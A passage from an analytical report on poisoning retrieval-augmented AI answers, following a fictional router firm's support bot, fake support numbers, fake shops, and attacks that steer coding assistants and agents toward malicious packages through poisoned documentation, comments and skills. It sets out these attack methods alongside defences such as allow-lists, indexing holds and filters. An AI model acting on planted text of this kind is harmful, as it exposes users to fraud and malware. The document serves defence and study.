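In the United States, the State Department Federal Credit Union warned its members in November 2025 that AI might mistakenly display a fraudulent number and make it look credible, according to CommentCaMarche's *Ne faites pas confiance aux résumés IA de Google*. In November 2026, the Indian government's cybercrime centre warned about fake customer-care numbers in search results and Google Maps, though not in AI answers. *Fake Customer Care Numbers* (Debroy, 2026) describes how the fake agent usually persuades the caller to install a remote-access app, then watches the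 screen while the caller opens a banking app.

Some of the usual protections don't work when the victim makes the call. Since August 2026, Swedish phone companies have had to block incoming calls that fake the caller's number, but Dagens PS's *Googles AI-svar serverar bluffnummer* notes that a customer who dials a fraudster's real number gets straight through. The remote-access programs used in these scams are legitimate products, so antivirus software doesn't flag them.

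### False numbers on and about Halden's forum

All these cases involve assistants that search the open web, whereas Halden's bot searches only Halden's articles and forum, so it can't retrieve a PDF from a university's site. Halden can also have the bot take the support number from a fixed list.

A company's forum could be useful to fraudsters even if they are targeting another company's customers. *Poisoning the Algorithm*, a post on hrtywhy's personal blog, describes Indonesian scammers who wanted Gemini to give their number to people trying to cancel a loan. They posted it in bulk on support forums that had nothing to do with loans, including those of Google and Spotify. This is one blogger's analysis, but it fits the pattern that ZeroFox described. A moderator of a router forum may think a spam thread about an airline's refund line is harmless and leave it up for a few days, but a search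 engine may copy it in that time and expose the airline's customers to the scam.

Moderators of other sites also have little reason to remove a false Halden number quickly. A customer who asks ChatGPT or Gemini for Halden's support line could be given that number, and nothing would appear in Halden's logs. Halden could regularly ask the main assistants for its number, using the wording customers use. If an assistant gave a false number in 2% of its answers, Halden would need to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It would therefore need to automate the test and save every answer with its sources.

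## Malicious downloads, software packages and shops in AI answers

The attacker behind a malicious download or fake shop only needs an AI answer to send users there, because they have already decided to install or buy something. A fraudster whose phone number appears in an answer still has to talk the caller into paying.

### Lookalike sites for PC utilities

On May 26, 2026, Microsoft described a campaign targeting people looking for free PC utilities, such as HWMonitor, which shows a computer's temperatures, and Display Driver Uninstaller, which removes graphics drivers. Microsoft had linked more than 150 domains to the campaign since March. People who use these programs often own powerful graphics cards, which the attackers wanted for mining cryptocurrency.

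A user who follows a link to one of the lookalike sites downloads the real program bundled with a malicious file. Opening the program silently installs a remote-access tool, which the attackers use to install mining software. The mining stops whenever the user puts a heavy load on the graphics card, so they may not notice anything.

Microsoft's post mostly analyzes the malware. It gives stronger evidence that victims reached the sites through SEO poisoning of ordinary search results than through chatbots. In April, Microsoft saw reports that chatbot users "may have been directed" to the malicious sites. Traffic data in scan records for the domains also listed chatbots as a possible source of visitors. Microsoft shows one chatbot answer that linked to the sites, but calls it illustrative and says it doesn't indicate a systemic issue with any AI service. Microsoft doesn't say how many victims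 came from a chatbot.

The post's opening paragraph is less careful and presents chatbots as an established route to the sites. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Recommendations Abused to Spread Cryptojacking Malware*, an entry in its AI incident database, goes further and says criminals manipulated the chatbots' responses. An AI system wrote that summary, and the database carries a notice that its entries don't represent the OECD's official views.

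Microsoft's evidence supports only the claim that at least one chatbot linked to the sites. The attackers had already pushed their pages up the search results, so a chatbot that searches the web could have found them there even if the attackers weren't targeting chatbots.

Including the real program with the malware is clever because the victim gets what they wanted. If the "repair tool" on Halden's forum fixed the red light while installing malware, customers might return to the thread to thank the attacker. Their replies would be honest and independent, and the bot could retrieve them too.

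### Coding assistants that import the wrong package

Programmers build software with packages of ready-made code, which they download from public registries such as Python's PyPI. Anyone can upload a package, and installing one can run its author's code immediately. A coding assistant that suggests a malicious package can therefore do as much damage as a chatbot that links to a malicious download.

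In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tested whether poisoned documentation could make an assistant suggest the attacker's package. The assistant uses RAG to look up code examples. The attacker takes a genuine example that uses a popular package and, as in PoisonedRAG, adds one part to get it retrieved and another to make the model suggest the attacker's package.

To target the retriever, the attacker adds a string of up to 20 tokens at the end of a line and tunes it to raise the document's average similarity to a sample of programmers' questions, much as GASLITE does for a topic. Meaningless strings are common in code, so this one may be less noticeable there than in a forum reply.

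The part for the model is a code comment that recommends the attacker's package, for example as a safer choice. Several language models write candidate comments, which the attacker translates into eight languages. The attacker then picks the comment $s$ that makes their own small model most likely to write the malicious package's name $l$:

$$P(l\mid x,s)=\prod_{t=1}^{|l|}P(l_t\mid x,s,l_1,\dots,l_{t-1})$$

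Here $x$ is the surrounding code and $l_t$ is the $t$-th token of the name. If a name has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the comment scores 0.36.

Ye and colleagues used 80% of their programming questions to build the attack and the rest to test it. The assistant retrieved ten passages per question, and an attack succeeded only if the generated code imported the malicious package. The table shows five of the 21 package names they tried.

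| Popular package | Change to the name | Planted passages among the ten | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib (Python) | "safe" added | 7.4 | 68% | 10% | 19% | 26% |
| pandas (Python) | "v2" added | 6.9 | 36% | 38% | 20% | 23% |
| requests (Python) | Misspelled | 5.3 | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scraper (Rust) | "rs" added | 9.4 | 63% | 67% | 47% | 96% |
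| uuid (JavaScript) | "safe" added | 1.7 | 10% | 1% | 4% | 5% |

The study's headline success rate of over 50% for popular packages such as matplotlib and seaborn describes the best cases. The rate exceeded 50% in only 12 of 126 combinations of package name and model, excluding the small model on which the researchers tuned the comments. Some of the rates are also imprecise. Those for seaborn are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only 15 test questions.

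More than seven of the ten passages GPT-4o received about matplotlib were planted, yet it imported the malicious package only 10% of the time. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, attacks that filled the context with planted text succeeded almost every time. Matplotlib's real name presumably appears so often in training data that models tend to write it whatever the passages recommend. Attacks using a misspelled name succeeded even less often, probably because models are good at correcting typos.

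Ye and colleagues suggest that JavaScript was harder to attack because programmers can import its packages in more ways. A simpler explanation, based on the table, is that fewer than two of the ten passages about uuid were planted.

The study also reports that the attack can work when planted texts make up only 0.01% of the corpus. But those texts made up 3% of the documents about matplotlib, and documents about other packages offer little competition for a question about matplotlib. The attack's success rate depended on the retriever. For sklearn, another Python package, success on GPT-4o-mini fell from 45% to 13% with a different encoder and to zero with two others.

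An attacker needs no technical skill to write a comment recommending the package on security grounds. Without a tuned string, such a comment still succeeded on GPT-4o-mini 19% of the time for matplotlib and 14% for pandas.

These laboratory tests used models that are now old. Ye and colleagues showed examples of the attack misleading the coding tools Cursor and Copilot but didn't measure how often it worked.

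### Agents that install the package themselves

Newer coding agents can install packages as well as suggest them. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, gave agents small Python projects with poisoned setup instructions and asked them to get the projects running. They tested 12 scenarios on nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands. A run counted as a catch only if the agent avoided or flagged the danger before installing anything.

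The agents corrected obvious misspellings in nearly every run, but were less reliable with plausible variants, such as a name without its hyphen. When the package name was correct but the instructions pointed to an untrusted server, almost every combination missed the attack. Thousands of legitimate projects tell users to download from an additional server, so the instruction looks normal. The fake utility sites exploit the same weakness by offering a correctly named program from the wrong source.

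The harness mattered as much as the model. The same model caught an untrusted server on the user's own machine in all 10 runs with one harness but in only 9 of 30 with another. When the untrusted server was on the internet, the model caught it in none of 10 runs with the first harness and all 10 with the second. An operator therefore can't assume that a model tested in one product will be equally safe in another.

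Security reminders in the prompt helped only with the danger they mentioned. Bagmar and Saraf closed most of the gap with an ordinary program that checks each package's name, source and version before installation. These checks don't depend on whether the documentation sounds convincing.

Attackers can also target skills, which are add-on files of instructions and examples that a coding agent treats as guidance. In *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026), Qu, Deng and colleagues hid malicious code in the examples, and agents reused that code in their own work. Bagmar and Saraf report that, under strong defences, openly stated commands in that study never worked, while the hidden code got through 11.6–33.5% of the time. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes skills that steer an agent towards the attacker's package during harmless tasks.

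Poisoned skills and setup instructions arrive in something the user chose to open or install, whereas in ImportSnare the retriever supplies the poisoned text without any choice by the user.

### Fake and abandoned shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands' intellectual property, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 brands. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The overall rate was 9% of 6,795 answers. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% gave a warning. About one in 20 of all answers therefore recommended a risky site.

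unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that Podqi classed 718 domains as risky, of which 367 were dead and 351 were suspected fakes. Landymore's headline, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (2026), oversimplifies by calling these scam websites, because a dead domain can't cheat a customer until someone registers it again and opens a shop there. The figures count domains, not how many answers led to a working fake shop.

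Podqi also has a commercial interest in the problem. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas en hasta 15%* (2026) reports that one of the brands, Madhappy, is a Podqi client. Podqi chose the brands, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and wrote the questions itself. Clubic adds that Podqi used different AI models to classify the sites in its two rounds of testing.

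A separate test gives the findings some support. In July, a firm called Searchable published results from more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. Infobae reports that about one in 15 answers containing web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. The rates were 10% for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. Perplexity did worst in both tests, but the order of ChatGPT and Gemini was reversed.

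ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that included a risky site, compared with 2% for Perplexity. But a warning may not address the risky site. In an answer about Birkenstock, ChatGPT cautioned that cheap copies were common on online marketplaces, then cited a dead domain as a source. Perplexity named the wrong site as the official one for the clothing brand Stüssy and called it the best starting point for authentic goods. In its reply to the study, Perplexity said it was consistently the most accurate AI in research tests, but did not explain the Stüssy answer.

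In June 2026, Ask Silver, a British service that checks suspected scams, found ChatGPT linking to working clones of the websites of Russell & Bromley, a shoe and handbag retailer, and Dunelm, which sells home furnishings. According to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), the clones offered discounts of up to 80%, took customers' money and card details, and delivered nothing. The request that Landymore reports in *ChatGPT Caught Recommending "Products" That Are Just Scams* was for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, not for bargains or unofficial sellers.

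Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone may have poisoned ChatGPT's underlying model, but ordinary retrieval seems more likely. Infobae reports that the clones appeared among an answer's sources and that OpenAI said it had removed them from its search index. Removing a page from an index would not change a model that had learned the false address in training.

### What counts as a data void

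Jones also pointed out that Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and that Next, a larger retailer, absorbed it. The brand no longer had an official website, but its customers were probably still searching for one. This is a data void, a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies the term to searches for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic".

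For a RAG system, the idea can be more exact. Let $G(q)$ be the set of reliable passages that answer question $q$. The number of them that reach the model is

$$v(q)=\big|R(q,\mathcal{D})\cap G(q)\big|$$

A question is a void for that system if $v(q)=0$ before anyone plants a text. In the original red-light example, the official help page ranked in the top three, so $v(q)=1$ and the question was not a void. The question would have been a void before Halden's staff wrote that page.

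In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how easily an attacker can fill a data void. They constructed 56 voids, published one web page for each, and then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The page's content or link appeared in 31% of the answers. The rate was 42% for pages on established domains and on new domains that the researchers had submitted to search engines. If the tests were spread evenly over the study's three levels of visibility, the rate was only about 8% for new domains that were left for search engines to find. An attacker whose page isn't in the index therefore gains little, even when no other pages compete to answer the question.

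When the chatbots cited or used the planted content, they warned about it only 27% of the time. Sceptical questions helped slightly. But all the questions used the attacker's terms or framing, so the 31% figure doesn't apply to people who ask about a subject in general.

Russell & Bromley fits the definition well. News reports about its collapse were reliable, but they didn't answer a request for popular bags. The right answer was that the old shop no longer existed, and few people write pages saying so.

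Dunelm fits less well because it has an official website and app. HWMonitor and the other utilities in Microsoft's campaign are also well known, and much has been written about matplotlib. Evidently, an attacker can succeed without a void by imitating the genuine source or outranking it. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that 1.7% of AI responses to login questions about some of the world's largest banks and retail brands contained malicious links. This is well below Podqi's 9%, as one would expect for well-covered brands, but Netcraft did not count dead domains as malicious.

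Podqi's study gives moderate support to the idea that risky sites appear more often where reliable text is scarce. They appeared about half as often in answers about large brands as in answers about small ones, which have fewer genuine pages to compete with a fake. But counterfeiters may also have targeted the small streetwear labels more heavily, which could produce the same difference on its own.

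Questions about regional websites are a better test because they concern the same brands as the other questions. The chatbots gave a risky site in 16% of their answers to these questions, compared with 6% for questions about where to buy. About 40 of the brands had no local shops, so the chatbots were looking for shops that didn't exist. Of the risky sites in the regional answers, 36% had a country ending or a region in their domain name, which made them seem to fit the request.

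The number of links could explain part of that difference. A question about regional sites asks for a list. If each link had a 1% chance of being risky, an answer with six links would contain at least one risky site with probability

$$1-0.99^{6}\approx 6\%$$

With 17 links, the probability would be about 16%. Comparing the risk per link would show how much of the difference came from longer lists.

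A Tom's Guide writer who shopped with ChatGPT treats it as a warning sign if only an AI assistant mentions a store. This is a sensible way to spot a void, though a determined fraudster can create other mentions.

### Pages written for the model or only found by it

ImportSnare and the study by Guerra and colleagues show that deliberate poisoning can work, because the researchers wrote the texts for that purpose. The utility sites and fake shops are weaker evidence of deliberate poisoning. They also work on people who arrive from an ordinary search engine, so their appearance in a chatbot's answer doesn't show that their owners were trying to influence chatbots, and a dead domain may have no attacker behind it.

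Text that makes little sense for a human visitor, such as the question-and-answer lists that Aurascape found on hacked university sites, would be stronger evidence that someone was deliberately targeting chatbots. A fake shop's photographs, prices and checkout don't show this, because the shop needs them for human customers anyway. Investigators could also look for pages that rank badly in normal search but appear often in AI answers, although a chatbot's extra queries can produce that pattern by accident.

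Guerra and colleagues cite a similar dispute over propaganda. The research they cite traced the Kremlin-linked sites in chatbots' answers to data voids, though some people had blamed Russian efforts to flood the web.

The remedy depends on whether the attacker is targeting search engines or the model. If a chatbot is only repeating search spam, removing the spam from the index should fix both the search results and the chatbot's answers. If the attacker is writing for the model, a page could pass as an ordinary article in search and still mislead the chatbot. Publishing reliable text on topics that have little of it helps in both cases.

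### Discontinued routers and other voids at Halden

Guerra and colleagues used five kinds of data void that Golebiewski and boyd identified, and four are easy to find at Halden. A breaking-news void forms whenever a bad update causes a fault that nobody has explained yet. Another comes from split vocabulary, as when the help page uses "status LED" and customers say "red light".

The attacker can also invent a name for the repair tool. A cautious customer who sees the name on the forum might ask the bot whether the tool is safe, but every passage that mentions the name would come from the attacker. Guerra and colleagues describe the same trick with an invented supplement that someone praises on a forum for parents.

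Discontinued models create the fourth kind, in which people still ask about something that others have stopped writing about. Suppose that Halden stopped selling an old router and deleted the router's help pages, but some customers still use it and ask where to download the latest firmware. The correct answer may be that Halden no longer provides any. An attacker can post a link to a malicious download in a quiet, years-old thread, where few people will be around to object.

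Few customers ask about an old model, but each of them is in more danger. Suppose that 200 people ask about this one. Moderators rarely visit the thread, so the post has a 0.9 chance of staying up. With little competition, the retriever returns it with probability 0.9 and the bot repeats it with probability 0.8. If the other two chances stay as they were for the red light, the expected number of victims is

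$$200 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \approx 10$$

The red-light attack had 60 expected victims among 10,000 customers, or 0.6%, compared with about 5% here. An attacker who planted replies about six such models could expect roughly as many victims as from the red-light attack, without waiting for a bad update.

Halden could fill these voids with little effort by keeping a short page for every discontinued router. Each page should state, in the words customers use, when updates ended and that Halden offers no newer firmware. It should also link to any old version still available. For regional support, Halden needs a page that lists the countries where it has an office and states plainly that it has none elsewhere.

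Halden can use the bot's logs to decide which pages to write first. It could search for questions where none of the three retrieved passages came from its own staff, then sort them by how often customers ask them. An employee would still have to read the results, because a staff-written passage may be about the wrong router, and a customer's reply may be correct. Ranking only by frequency would leave the old models until last, so Halden should give extra priority to download requests.

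## Controlling which sources the support bot may read

Better help pages give Halden's bot more good text to find, but they don't remove the planted reply. Halden can keep that reply out of the index by deciding in advance which sources the bot may read.

### Four source policies

| Policy | Where it stops the planted reply | What the bot loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official articles only | Indexing | Whatever customers learn before staff write it up | Writing articles quickly |
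| Official articles and confirmed replies | Indexing, unless staff approve it by mistake | Replies that nobody has checked yet | Staff time for every reply |
| Official articles and the whole forum | Only at ordinary moderation | Nothing from the forum | Little beyond moderation |
| Open web search | Only at the search engine's ranking and spam filters | Halden's control over the index | Search fees and regular testing |

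If the bot can read only official articles, the expected number of people it misleads falls from 60 to zero. But it has no information about the red light until staff publish an article, which may take a week. Meanwhile, some customers will open the forum thread themselves or ask ChatGPT, and either could lead them to the "repair tool", so the expected total number of people misled falls by less than 60.

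Under the second policy, an employee checks that a fix works and that any phone number or download is Halden's, then approves the reply. Suppose staff wrongly approve one planted reply in 50. Replacing the 0.8 chance of indexing with 0.02 gives

$$10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.02 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 1.5$$

expected victims. The drawback is the labour. If customers post 400 replies a day and each takes two minutes to read, the reading alone takes more than 13 hours a day. Halden could run the retriever privately over the unconfirmed replies and send staff only those that would have reached the top three for real questions. The attacker writes the planted reply to rank well, so it would probably be among the first that staff see.

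Indexing the whole forum keeps the early reports but doesn't reduce the 60 expected victims. Open web search adds useful pages, such as an internet provider's outage notice when the router isn't at fault. But the attacker can then use any site the search engine indexes, including hacked university sites like those that carried false airline phone numbers, and Halden can't delete pages from that index.

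Halden could also vary the policy by subject. The bot could take Halden's phone number and firmware only from official pages, since Halden never needs customers to supply them, and use confirmed replies for troubleshooting.

### Allowed pages rather than allowed domains

An allow-list limits the bot to approved sources, which makes it safer against unfamiliar sites than a blocklist, which excludes only the sources it names. A blocklist misses any public forum that isn't on it, as in the WARP test, and Zhang and colleagues add that it misses ordinary sites that attackers have hacked.

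An allow-list has the same weakness if its entries are too broad. Even Halden's own domain may host the forum and customers' comments under the help articles. Halden should therefore choose entries by who can write on a page rather than who owns the domain, and list only the sections that its staff control.

Search engines also have trouble separating a site's reputation from the quality of individual posts. Google has a policy against placing third-party content on an established site mainly to exploit that site's ranking, but it doesn't count forums and comment sections as violations. Without that exception, many honest forums might break the rule. A domain's reputation is still weak evidence about any particular post on it.

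### Holding new posts back

Halden could wait a few days before indexing a post, to give moderators and users time to remove it. Suppose they remove 30% of the surviving planted replies each day. The chance that a reply lasts $h$ days is $0.7^h$, or about 0.5 after two days and 0.08 after seven. If the crawler copies whatever survives a seven-day hold, the expected number of victims falls from 60 to about 10.

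That estimate assumes somebody would eventually notice every planted reply. If 20% are so plausible that nobody ever removes them, the chance of surviving a week is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.7^7 \approx 0.27$$

and the expected number of victims is about 32. A polite reply recommending a tool could easily belong to that 20%.

A hold also delays honest posts. The official article may be ready after seven days, so a hold that long would remove most of the benefit of including the forum. A two-day hold would keep more of that benefit. Halden could also hold only posts that contain a link, a phone number or the name of a program, though fraudsters can disguise phone numbers, as they did in the Dark Sourcery campaign.

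Edits have to restart the waiting period. A moderator of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, told 404 Media about a user who asked for advice about cholesterol, waited for comments, and then edited the post to add a link to an app. The moderator believed that the app's creators had written the thread. A system that checked only the original post would have missed the link.

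The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) offers some anecdotal support for a hold. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM tries to get brands cited in AI answers, said that ChatGPT had cited some of its Reddit posts within a day and that Reddit had since removed some of those posts. Ahmed keeps publishing so that a new post is available when an old one disappears, but this wouldn't work against a hold that lasts longer than the posts do. The size of the benefit is unknown, because Ahmed gives no figures and none of the four corpus-stage defences that Xu and colleagues describe delays indexing.

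### Account history and votes

Halden could multiply each passage's similarity score by a trust weight, such as 1 for staff, 0.95 for accounts more than a year old and 0.8 for new accounts. The table applies these invented weights to the red-light example, assuming both honest customers have accounts more than a year old.

| Passage | Original score | Attacker has a new account | Attacker has an old account |
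|---|---|---|---|
| Planted reply | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Customer with the same red light | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Customer whose restart helped for a day | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Official help page | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The planted reply drops out of the top three if it comes from a new account. If the account is old, the reply ranks first again, but the official page now ranks third and reaches the model. Much of the benefit therefore comes from favouring staff pages, which Halden can do without judging whether forum users are trustworthy.

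The weights also penalise honest newcomers, and many people join a router forum only because their router has just broken. If both customers in the example had new accounts, their scores would fall below 0.70, and an attacker with an old account would easily outscore them.

A brand can simply buy an old account, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). Marketers also "warm up" accounts by posting on unrelated subjects first, and some pay real people to post, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026). Checking that users are human wouldn't stop these paid posters.

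Votes are even easier to fake. Novaknown reports that a Reddit upvote sells for two cents and that lifting a planted post into the range that chatbots quote costs about 40 cents. These figures are rough, because Novaknown is a small outlet and took its price from a vote seller's website, but the cost would have to be far higher to deter a fraudster. PPC Land's *Reddit at 21* reports that Reddit revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, which shows that fake voting is common but not how much of it Reddit misses. On Halden's forum, where a useful reply may get three or four votes, a fraudster could match that with a few spare accounts.

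Honest votes can mislead as well. Zhang and colleagues cite research on Reddit in which some communities consistently upvoted low-credibility content.

### Finding and deleting a bad passage

Halden should record each passage's post address and ID, the author's account, when the passage was copied and which employee approved it. It should also record which passages the model received for each answer. If a customer reports a false number, staff can find its source, other posts by the same account and every answer that may have repeated it. In the invented example, 1,500 customers receive the harmful advice once the reply is in the index, and 150 follow it. Good records would let Halden warn many of the others in time, if it has their contact details.

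Two of the corpus-stage defences surveyed by Xu and colleagues help with this search. RAGForensics traces a malicious answer to the passages responsible, and *Who Taught the Lie?* scores each passage's responsibility from retrieval and response signals. The other two, D-RAG and *Proof-Carrying Answers*, deal with where a text came from. *Proof-Carrying Answers* uses cryptography to tie an answer to its evidence. This could prove that a reply came unaltered from Halden's forum, but not that its advice is safe.

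When a moderator deletes a post, the forum software can send its ID to the index, which then drops the matching passages immediately. This changes the earlier comparison of daily and weekly crawls, which came out equal for a planted reply that moderators delete after one day. With immediate deletion, the copy disappears along with the post. A daily crawl copies the reply at a random point in its one-day life, so the copy lasts 12 hours on average. A weekly crawl copies it only one time in seven, so the average is

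$$\tfrac{1}{7} \times 12 \text{ hours} \approx 1.7 \text{ hours}$$

Less frequent crawling is therefore safer once deletion works properly, although honest replies also take longer to reach the bot.

Many systems cache answers to common questions so that the model doesn't have to write them again. Halden should delete the passage from the index first and then clear every cached answer that used it. If it cleared the cache first, a customer could ask the question before the passage was deleted, and the bot would save the false answer again. Halden also needs a permanent list of deleted IDs so that it can remove them again if it restores the index from a backup. Other customers may have quoted the planted reply in their own posts, so staff should also search for the phone number or the tool's name.

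### What Reddit and Wikipedia have done

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers responded to spam from peptide companies by banning new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They still allowed both subjects in weekly group threads, according to PPC Land. One moderator said agencies posted broad questions that many members would want to answer, then placed brand names in the replies.

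Zhang and colleagues say that a supplement forum changed its moderation after publicity about their WARP draft, but the dates make a causal link doubtful. They cite Koebler's June 3 report on a decision the moderators had already made in May, and 404 Media covered WARP about a week later. In these reports, the moderators blame the companies and the growing interest in peptides, and don't mention the study.

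Weekly threads might make planted replies harder to retrieve, since a general title matches few questions and a new thread has had little time to rise in search results. None of the reports includes a before-and-after measurement. AI systems can still access the older threads. One moderator worried about punishing innocent members.

In July 2026 Reddit announced that its automated systems had caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter, and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. The Star describes the drop in exposure as a fall from a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) compares it with the previous three months. The figure measures what Reddit's users see, but a chatbot can retrieve a reply that hardly anyone has read, so AI answers may have benefited less. Reddit also depends heavily on community moderators, who made more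 than 52% of removals in the second half of 2025.

A study of persuasion gives a rough idea of how often fake accounts survive. University of Zurich researchers secretly ran 34 AI-written accounts on a Reddit debate forum. Within two weeks, 21 were hidden from other users, but the other 13 kept posting. Losing accounts at that rate would inconvenience a fraudster, who could open more.

Wikipedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose who is paying them, but this does little against people who are willing to lie. English Wikipedia has long asked search engines not to index a new article until a volunteer has reviewed it or 90 days have passed. This is a large-scale version of Halden's hold, but it doesn't cover edits to existing articles, which WARP would use. Review can also fail. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on Chinese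 Wikipedia went undiscovered for more than a decade.

### Search companies' rules on manipulating AI answers

Google extended its definition of spam to AI responses on May 15, 2026. The change clarified the scope of existing rules without adding new ones, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). Those rules list fake customer-support contacts as fraud. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

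Microsoft revised Bing's guidelines in February. Search Engine Journal reports that the section on keyword stuffing now covers text designed to trigger AI citations, and that a new section deals with prompt injection. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*, offenders risk demotion or removal from Bing.

These penalties mostly fall on websites. A fraudster who posts on Halden's forum risks losing a free account, while Halden risks its search ranking. The rules therefore encourage Halden to moderate but barely deter the attacker. There is little direct evidence of the rules' effect on AI answers. They had not stopped the practice by September 2026, when thousands of Dark Sourcery posts were still appearing every day, though there might have been more without them.

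Bing's guidelines let forum owners keep a page out of Copilot's answers with a "noarchive" tag, so Halden could put the tag on new threads until someone has reviewed them. Google's AI features support similar tags, including "noindex", which removes a page from search altogether. This would protect customers who ask other companies' assistants, but it would also hide honest new threads from them.

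### Whether to exclude public posts

The WARP researchers hesitate to recommend blocking public platforms, even though it barely lowered their reports' scores, because it also removes people's first-hand experience.

Writing official pages faster won't fill all their gaps. A company may be slow to admit that its update is faulty and is unlikely to publish that a recommended fix stops working after a day. In the red-light example, a customer provided that information.

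However, if the bot can still read public posts, it depends on moderators who never agreed to protect it. Harold Triedman, one of the WARP researchers, told 404 Media that language models "export their trust" to the people who moderate Reddit and Wikipedia. Tingwei Zhang pointed out that moderators can't forbid an ordinary restaurant recommendation just because it might influence a model, and thinks the problem is more for AI companies to solve.

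The choice also depends on whose losses count. Suppose unconfirmed forum replies let the bot help 2,000 customers who would otherwise phone Halden. At $20 a call, Halden saves $40,000. If the 60 expected victims lose $500 each, their losses total $30,000. Including the forum looks worthwhile in total, but Halden keeps the savings while its customers bear the losses. A company that considers only its own budget will therefore accept too much risk unless courts make it pay for its customers' losses.

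Halden can avoid much of this conflict by having staff, rather than the bot, read the unconfirmed posts. A sudden rise in complaints about a red light would prompt an employee to investigate and publish a notice that day. The bot would still lack answers to rare problems, such as a fault that affects one old router with one internet provider, because no employee is likely to confirm a fix. For those questions, it could send customers to the forum's search page, where they can see who wrote each reply and whether anyone disagreed.

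## Answering safely when some retrieved text is malicious

Source controls will sometimes fail. An employee may approve the wrong reply, or a plausible post may go unnoticed until the holding period ends. The model then receives the planted text alongside legitimate passages, and the bot has to avoid repeating it. Xu and colleagues surveyed 56 defence papers, 33 of which describe defences that act mainly during or after retrieval. Few of the 56 test their defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

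### Filtering by word counts

Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, start from a weakness of PoisonedRAG. Its planted texts pack the words of the question and the false answer into a short passage, while honest passages usually cover more ground. A small language model reads the question with each retrieved passage and drafts an answer. The filter then calculates

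$$\mathrm{density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w\in(q\oplus\hat a)\cap d}\mathrm{freq}(w,d)}{\mathrm{unique}(d)}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\hat a$ the draft answer and $d$ the passage. The top line counts how often words from the question or the draft occur in the passage, including words with a similar meaning. The bottom line is the number of different words in the passage. The filter discards any passage that scores 0.2 or more.

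Suppose the planted reply on Halden's forum has 40 different words, and matching words occur 14 times in it. It scores 14/40 = 0.35, so the filter discards it. A customer's rambling story with 90 different words and 12 matches scores 12/90 ≈ 0.13, so the filter keeps it.

In the tests, the system retrieved two planted and two honest passages per question and gave the model up to two of those that passed the filter. The table shows correct answers and attack success with GPT-4. The classifier in the last column combines word density with three other statistics, including perplexity.

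| Question set | Clean corpus | Planted texts, no filter | Density filter | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 91% / 9% | 0% / 90% | 87% / 9% | 91% / 9% |
| MS MARCO | 85% / 5% | 17% / 82% | 84% / 9% | 85% / 6% |
| Natural Questions | 83% / 2% | 12% / 87% | 82% / 3% | 81% / 3% |

Edemacu and colleagues don't report how many honest passages the density filter discards, but the number can be large. On HotpotQA, no planted text got past the filter, yet accuracy with LLaMA-3 fell from 67% on a clean corpus to 54%. The discarded honest passages must account for most of that loss. On MS MARCO, tightening the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 cut attack success from 9% to 5% but also cut accuracy from 84% to 62%.

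Halden would probably get false alarms on its best passages, because a short official notice that opens with the customer's question and answers it in a few lines has much the same word statistics as a planted text.

The tests also used only PoisonedRAG texts, and the classifier had been trained on other texts in the same style. No test included an attacker who knew about the filter. ToxicRAG's planted stories run to 220 words and would probably score lower, simply because they contain more distinct words.

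### Grouping passages that look alike

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for planted texts that resemble one another. An attacker who has a model write five texts for one question tends to get similar texts, whose embeddings lie close together. TrustRAG sorts the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, which places two centres among the embeddings, assigns each passage to the nearer one, and moves the centres until the groups settle. TrustRAG then discards the tighter group if its texts also share much of their wording.

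A single planted text doesn't form a group that TrustRAG can detect, so a second stage handles it. The model writes down relevant information from its training and compares it with the retrieved passages. It drops conflicting or irrelevant passages, then chooses whether to base its answer on that information or on the retrieved text.

The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

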